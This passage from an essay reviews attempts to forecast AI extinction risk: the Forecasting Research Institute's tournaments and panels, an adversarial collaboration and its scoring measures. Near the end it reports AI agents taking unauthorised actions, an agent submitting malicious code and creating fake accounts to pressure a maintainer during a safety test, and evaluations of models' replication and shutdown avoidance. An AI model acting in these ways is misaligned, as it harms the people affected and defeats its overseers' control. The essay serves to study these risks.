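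Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had described the main difficulty a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Feedback on forecasts of existential risk is slow, and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who did this well gave lower estimates of extinction risk from every cause. The institute is testing whether the skill is an early sign of reliable forecasting about the distant future. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this scoring method can encourage groupthink. When there is little evidence to find, participants in a later tournament could do well by starting from the median forecasts of this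 one.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups differed most on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. But the AI experts disagreed among themselves by much more than that, with a quarter of them giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less.

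Four months of discussion changed few minds. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime. Karger and colleagues suggest confirmation bias as another explanation. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. Karger and colleagues think people may look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to prove them wrong soon. However, anyone who expects the danger to appear only with superhuman AI would also have had no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024, so the pattern fits that view equally well.

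### Accuracy by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute reports the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

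Some people had expected the superforecasters to be more accurate. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that superforecasters had beaten experts in Tetlock's earlier research and concluded that everyone should revise their view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the extinction estimates but wrote that if any deserved weight, it was the superforecasters'. The new scores remove much of the reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimates.

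Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. If a forecaster with a theory of AI does no better than the trend rule, their forecasts give outsiders little reason to believe the theory.

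### Four surprises about AI

Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the resolved questions were about benchmarks for language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects; and QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long texts. The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, had also disagreed in advance about this milestone.

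The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, along with the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results had largely the same cause. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and once that happened, high scores on all the tests became likely together. An outsider therefore can't treat the results as independent and multiply the ratios, which would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts and be strong evidence that they understood AI progress better. Independence would also mean that the superforecasters had given the four results together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500, and both figures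 are far too low.

If any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was certain to do well enough on the other three tests, the probability of all four results equals the probability of the gold medal. Superforecasters put that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%, so the ratio falls from 65 to 3.7. A less extreme assumption is that the three benchmarks rose together but the medal was independent of them. The benchmarks then count as one question with a ratio of about 2.6, and multiplying by 3.7 gives about 10. The true ratio is probably between 4 and 10.

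An outsider who trusted the two groups equally might start with a 1.7% estimate of extinction from AI, halfway between their medians. A ratio of 3.7 would shift the weights to 79% for the experts and 21% for the superforecasters, raising the estimate to 2.4%. Even a ratio of 65 would raise it only to just under 3%, the experts' own median. These figures assume that skill at forecasting benchmarks is also skill at forecasting extinction. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the ratio of 3.7 would raise the estimate from 1.7% to just under 1.8%.

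The experts may also have done better on AI because experts tend to expect a lot from technology. They also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and that expectation made them less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

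More importantly, the likelihood ratios compare experts with superforecasters, but the dispute about extinction is between people who are worried and people who aren't, and the experts and superforecasters each included both. A commenter under the institute's announcement quotes a passage from the tournament's report that describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. The results on those indicators can therefore do little to show which side is right.

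### What a correlation near zero can hide

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy gives limited evidence so far about whose long-term estimates to believe.

Accuracy here covers all the resolved questions, on subjects from bioweapons to carbon capture. The institute's summary gives no separate correlation for the AI questions, although that would be more informative. If people who expected rapid technological progress did well on the AI questions and badly on the hydrogen ones, their overall scores would be average, and the results would not show any link between accuracy about AI and worry about AI.

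Luck also weakens correlations. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions reflects lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15, because random error in the scores multiplies the correlation by the square root of that fraction. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation of 0.15 is barely distinguishable from zero.

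The risk estimates may also be noisy. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought this mattered less for the tournament, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it. If question wording moved participants' answers by even a small fraction of that amount, it could hide a real relationship between their risk estimates and their accuracy.

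The participants were also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long taken extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating extinction risk with strangers were probably more open to unorthodox ideas than their colleagues. A correlation among the people who stayed may not hold for experts or forecasters in general.

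Other good forecasters might have given different answers. In the discussion of *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a commenter pointed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record that gave much higher estimates of the danger from AI. Another commenter, under the institute's announcement, noticed that several forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for repeated success in his contest were also more worried than the average superforecaster, but admitted that there were only a few of them and that many belonged to the same community. These cases make it harder to treat 0.38% as the view of good forecasters in general, though they don't show that better forecasters are more worried.

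A strong correlation between accuracy and low estimates of extinction risk would not have settled the matter either. Many of the questions were about things that stayed the same, so people who generally expect little to change would have scored well. They would also have given extinction a low probability, whether or not they knew anything about AI. The tournament offers some evidence of such general outlooks, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war.

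A correlation between short-run accuracy and views on extinction risk would be more persuasive if it held among people with similar estimates of other dangers and was stronger for AI questions than for questions about hydrogen. Temperament would then be a less likely explanation. The correlation could still reflect a correct view of how fast AI is improving, which is only one of the premises needed to argue that AI could cause extinction.

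### Whether anyone can measure skill at rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is a more basic problem than the shortage of questions, which is that extinction from AI is too unlike anything forecasters have been scored on. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it, because alien landings are too unlike elections. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from thousands of small ones and the physics of impacts. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see no set of similar cases and no theory that could replace one.

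Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ordinary scores can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always states it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. F is better, but they almost always give the same answers, and they differ only on events that hardly ever happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts F would need to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. F would need about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

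These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events in the example, so the luck of who gets easier questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Measuring this skill is therefore hard but possible, though 38 questions on mixed subjects are far too few.

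The gap between the tournament's medians for AI is easier to test than the gap between F and G. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.4% chance to each of 100 independent disasters, another gives 3%, and none of them happens. The first forecaster gave this outcome a probability of 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%, and the second 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the likelihood ratio is about 14 in favour of the lower estimates. That is useful evidence, but a single disaster would reduce the ratio to 1.8, and with only ten questions it could never exceed 1.3. A hundred questions without a disaster would also favour a forecaster who says "one in a million" over one who says 1% by only 2.7 to 1.

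A hundred independent disasters are hard to find, and they would have to be events like coups and dam failures. A forecaster who judged those well would have shown skill at predicting ordinary rare events, but that skill might not apply to superhuman AI. The alien landing example has the same problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster unsure about a small risk is safer near the top of the plausible range. People who believe AI will change the world are also more likely to work on it. These reasons are fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader pointed out that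 if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it.

People who work in forecasting have replied that a word like "negligible" is also an estimate, but one too vague to hold its author to. They also think track records on AI provide some information. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI progresses, others have reason to doubt that person's claim that AI is all hype. Forecasters can also say how much an intermediate event, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts power to a whole country, would change their estimate of the danger, so that others could learn something about their reasoning long before 2100.

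This reply works against people who dismiss the danger because they think AI will advance slowly, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose optimism rests mainly on slow adoption and human control. They accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably keep doing so. They deny only that this makes the person a good judge of extinction risk, and the tournament's results so far give no reason to disagree.

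### Newer panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys every month. It includes experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP should produce far more scored forecasts about AI than the 2022 tournament did.

Events have already surprised LEAP's forecasters. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters about the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. AI did so in November 2026. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, top forecasters had that summer given AI only a 5% chance of solving one during the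 year. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

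On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than experts do, a reversal of the two groups' earlier positions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and a new model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had also revised their view of AI's effect on society upwards by about twice as much as the experts had. For an outsider deciding which group to follow, a group's old record is therefore a poor guide to its new forecasts if its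 members have changed their minds in response to that record.

LEAP also asked experts directly how much the speed of AI progress affects the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes one.

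| By the end of | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without assuming either scenario, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. So if an expert with these median views became certain of rapid progress because the people who predicted it were proved completely right, the expert's estimate for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5%.

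Most of the remaining disagreement concerns what happens once AI is very capable. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach such a scale, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. LEAP asked about smaller disasters: the chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, so the result will hardly favour either group. A disaster of that size also would not by itself show whether people learn from it.

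Some new panels produce forecasts that no one can score soon. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study from late 2025 that used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The method can show where experts agree, but they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

Alexander reports that AI models now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and in September 2026 the institute launched a dashboard on which a group of models estimates the chance of various catastrophes. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt these estimates as they have to doubt the superforecasters' estimates, because the models also earned their record on other kinds of question. But models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so researchers could finally collect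 enough forecasts of rare events to tell F from G. Researchers can also measure how quickly the models' accuracy falls as questions become less familiar. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if some other event happened. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on models' forecasts about superhuman AI, since most of the important questions there are conditional.

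### What resolves in 2030

The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, but if he hasn't, it will be only about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour, because both groups expected that outcome.

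Other questions cover US spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and software's share of the US economy. These could test whether skill at predicting what AI can do extends to predicting its effects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, doubts that it will. Nardo argues that people with strong records on AI mostly earned them by taking trend lines in capabilities seriously, and that their predictions about politics and culture have been much worse.

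The 2030 results will also give participants a record over eight years instead of three, and the institute plans to check again whether the most accurate forecasters have different views about extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But the AI questions the institute highlights for 2030 are about how capable AI becomes and how it affects the economy. None is about whether AI systems will pursue what their developers intend, so even a perfect score would not test the most disputed premise.

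## Attempts to find checkable claims on which the rival views differ

In the 2022 tournament, the organisers chose the questions, and people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the near future. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked 22 people with opposing views to find the questions that divided them. They found very few that mattered, and one of the best should reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5% once its answer is known.

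### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. According to Wharton's profile of Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 that covers two such studies.

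Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. Participants also argued on a forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to the newly released GPT-4.

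Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each group could state the other's main arguments. But a commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics, when they summarised the other side, left out one concerned participant's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics had argued that many things would have to go wrong for it to die out. People who treat survival as the default become less worried with every step added to the story of a catastrophe, while people who treat extinction as the default become more worried with every safeguard that has to hold. Events by 2030 are unlikely to show which default is right.

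Another commenter argued that a long argument is probably weak if it can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. That concern is reasonable, but the researchers had picked these sceptics partly for their low estimates in a tournament where participants had already discussed the risk for months, so they were probably harder to persuade than other good forecasters. Small changes of mind are also common when opponents collaborate. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% found it complicated.

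### How to score a question

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. They turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated the risk each person's estimates implied if the answer was no, since a person's present estimate of the risk must equal the average of their estimates for "yes" and "no", weighted by the chance of each answer.

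Their first measure, value of information, is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. If someone's estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the change is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is how much a forecaster's logarithmic score improves on average from using *q* instead of *p*, if *q* is correct. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The value of information averages the two possible changes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

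value of information = P(yes) × D(*q* if yes, *p*) + P(no) × D(*q* if no, *p*)

Someone might put the risk at 20% and give a question a 35% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise their estimate to 28%, and a no would lower it to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for a yes and 0.00266 for a no, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217 for this person. The question therefore provides about 2% of that value, even though a yes would move the estimate by eight percentage points. The concerned group's best questions scored about this well.

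The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer should bring two people. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). The score is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the answer. The researchers weight the two possible answers using a probability between the two people's own. A negative score means the answer should increase their disagreement.

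The 22 participants found no question close to the ideal, which is one where people disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. Such a question is easy to invent. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. They differ because the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second 44%. By 2030, they would agree almost completely.

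### What the best question could settle

Participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. This question did more than any other to narrow the disagreement between opponents. Of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, 49 had a version of it as their most useful question resolving by 2030.

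Rosenberg and colleagues use one pair's result as typical. In that pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptic gave METR's finding a 15% chance and would barely change their risk estimate if it happened. The concerned participant gave it a 31.5% chance, and would raise their risk estimate to 30.5% if it happened and lower it to 19.4% if it didn't. The finding would therefore widen the gap to about 30 points, and its absence would narrow the gap to about 19.

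Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure to calculate that the pair's disagreement should shrink by 5.35%, which they express as 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Weighting the two gaps directly, with the same combined probability of 22%, gives a reduction of about one point.

Even that reduction depends on whose probability for METR's finding is right. Under the same averaging rule, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points if the chance is 31.5%, as the concerned participant thinks, and falls to 20.9 if it is 15%, as the sceptic thinks.

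An outsider could learn more from the answer than either participant, because it also shows which of them forecast it better. Suppose the outsider trusts the two equally and so starts with an extinction estimate of about 11.6%. If METR reports the dangerous abilities, the participants' new estimates average about 15%. But the concerned participant had thought this result about twice as likely as the sceptic had. If skill at forecasting this question carries over to judging extinction risk, the concerned participant now deserves about two-thirds of the weight, and the outsider should move to about 21%. If there is only a one in ten chance that the skill carries over, the outsider should move to about 16%.

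### Why the two sides wanted different evidence

The table shows each group's median answers to some of the questions. The last two columns give the median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 if the answer is yes and if it is no. Each figure is a separate median, so these two don't always average to the group's initial estimate.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk, concerned (yes / no) | Risk, sceptics (yes / no) |
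|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find replication, resource acquisition and shutdown avoidance | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median risk estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
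| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment. An agreed theoretical solution would lower the median member's estimate of the risk from about 25% to 2%, but it would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Many sceptics had little reason to change their minds because they already expected people to keep AI under control and distrusted long theoretical arguments.

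Many sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, so they cared whether forecasters would come to expect technology that could do it. They also doubted that AI would seek power, and would have become more worried if an AI had swung an election without anyone telling it to.

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took such a change as a sign that surprising new information had appeared. Relying on other people's judgement in this way would be sensible, but it doesn't identify the information. It would also do little to reconcile the groups, since the median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers' views. If those researchers don't become less worried, which both sides thought likely, the concerned group will become more worried and the sceptics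 won't change their view.

These estimates are also quite unstable. Participants answered one question, about two AI-caused disasters, the second much larger than the first, in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version. The concerned group's median estimate if both disasters happened was 37% in the short version and 17% in the long one. With only 11 people in each group and such large swings, small differences between questions mean little.

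### Why growth and capabilities separate the views poorly

The answers to six of the questions would not have changed the median person's estimate of extinction risk in either group. One of these questions was whether the US would require testing of AI systems. The groups put the probability at 80% and 10%, so one of them would turn out to be much better at predicting American regulation, but neither group thought the answer had any bearing on extinction.

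Another proposed test was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year. Some participants pointed out that it had grown that fast in the late 1990s, so such growth wouldn't be strong evidence of powerful AI. Much faster growth would be stronger evidence, but participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

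Many questions about AI capabilities failed to separate the groups because both made similar forecasts. Both thought AI would probably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030 (65% and 70%). Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Progress of this kind confirms a premise that the groups largely share.

Participants forecast whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one problem from a list that included the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 appears to have already settled this as a yes. The median sceptic had given that outcome a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of 2.

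That result gives an outsider very little reason to trust the sceptics about extinction. They had spent about ten minutes on the question, and their view of the risk hardly depended on the answer. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. In the 2022 tournament, the experts had given AI a higher chance of winning Olympiad gold than superforecasters had, so the experts look better on that mathematical milestone, although the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, look better on the other.

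The groups did disagree about how long AI would take to become the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected robots to improve slowly, firms to adopt AI slowly, and people to remain necessary for a long tail of important tasks. The groups gave similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being.

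Some of the sceptics' optimism about this century therefore depends on AI's power growing slowly, which people can partly check. One question was whether an AI-controlled robot could assemble a detailed model car by 2030. The concerned group gave this a 20% chance and the sceptics 5%, and both would become more worried if it happened. But the answer should reduce a typical pair's disagreement by less than 3%.

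### Where the METR question stands in late 2026

AI agents have become much more capable since participants answered the METR question. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, including programs that would take people weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of "rogue deployment" by AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

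METR's later work suggests that the answer is still no. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That judgement would be surprising if the models could reliably spread and resist shutdown, though it is not a finding that they lack all three abilities in the forecasting question.

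A no from METR in 2026 only weakly supports the sceptics, because the question stays open until the end of 2030. The same judgement in 2030 about much stronger models would be more reassuring, provided METR's tests could detect the abilities.

People may also disagree about what counts as a yes. An AI could replicate by renting a server and copying itself onto it, or by breaking into guarded data centres and running on many machines at once, which is far harder. The evaluators decide what counts as "effective". One sceptic objected that a model might only barely have all three abilities, and that discovering them would probably lead people to improve safeguards. Some concerned participants thought it would be partly reassuring if evaluators could detect these abilities by 2030.

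Real incidents are more direct evidence of what AI systems try to do. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute later described a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and says no harm resulted.

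Another of the 2023 questions was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive model after it sought power, for example by hacking or by trying to manipulate people into acting on its behalf. The behaviour described above seems to fit, but a yes also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the model. The median sceptic would put the risk at only 0.20% after a yes, compared with 0.12% after a no. The sceptics had asked for demonstrations, but most of those that seemed at all likely by 2030 would hardly have changed their estimates.

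### Later searches for better questions

The 2023 study considered one question at a time. A sceptic might worry little about a model that could replicate, or about one that deceived its developers, but a great deal about a model that did both. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know how people would react to several surprises together.

The institute's conditional trees can represent combinations of events. To build one, researchers ask an expert which event in the next few years would most change their view of the risk. They then ask what would matter next if that event happened and if it didn't. Each branch ends in an estimate of the final risk. *Conditional Trees* (2024) reported that questions from these interviews were on average about nine times as informative to a small group of superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Careful interviews can therefore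 produce better questions, but even those may settle only a small part of the disagreement.

Other opponents looked for points of agreement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would probably soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, that alignment was unsolved, and that AI would be at least as important as the internet. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived (roughly, AI that can do everything people can do with their minds), but that it would no longer be a normal technology if strong AGI arrived and spread in the near future.

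Both sides expected high benchmark scores, so the scores can't be evidence for one side over the other. The same is true of much of what AI does before it reaches strong AGI. The statement is useful mainly because outsiders can learn from it which successful predictions to ignore when choosing between the two views.

### New dates and the same dispute about risk

AI's mathematical results in 2026 changed some people's expectations about when superhuman AI will arrive. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

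Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves faster and faster by speeding up AI research. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

If AI matches the best experts by 2030, Patel will have a much better record on timelines than Erdil. But neither forecaster's date implies a probability of catastrophe. For someone who already expected superhuman AI this century, an earlier date raises the risk mainly by leaving less time to solve alignment. How much that matters depends on how hard alignment is.

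An early date would matter more to someone who thought AI couldn't become powerful enough to threaten humanity this century. A sceptic who expected AI to become the main force in the world in 2450 would have to reconsider if Patel turned out to be right. But they might still believe that developers will keep AI under control, or that some people would survive almost anything.

The table sets out the main candidates for a test between the rival views. The percentages are the group medians from the 2023 study.

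| Claim | What each view predicts | When it resolves | How far it bears on superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches top scores on most existing benchmarks | Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect this | Within a few years | Hardly at all, since both sides expect it |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Concerned 10%, sceptics 20% | Happened in November 2026 | Very little; it shows what AI can do in a field where people can check the answers |
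| AI matches the best experts in every field | Patel expects it by 2030; Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 | 2030 to 2040 | Shows how much time is left, but not how hard alignment is |
| World output exceeds its previous peak by 15% in a year | Concerned 43%, sceptics 2% | By 2070 | Disputed; participants disagreed about whether it would be a good or a bad sign |
| Evaluators find that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned 25%, sceptics 1% | End of 2030 | Moderately; it shows that AI could escape control, but not that it would try |
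| Developers try to disable an expensive model after it seeks power | Concerned 30%, sceptics 5% | 2030 | Moderately; it is evidence about motives, but only in models that people can still catch |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | Both groups 5% | 2030 | A great deal if the experts are right, but it can't show which group forecasts better |
| Alignment methods keep working as models become stronger | Incrementalists expect failures to grow gradually and visibly; MIRI expects the worst problems to stay hidden until AI is too strong to stop | With each new generation of models | The most direct test, but MIRI also expects methods to appear to work at first |

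## The records of individual forecasters

Tournaments and panels mostly publish medians, which reveal little about how any one person reasons. A few people have spent years publishing both their predictions and their reasons, so outsiders can check which premises of each person's view of superhuman AI have already been tested.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

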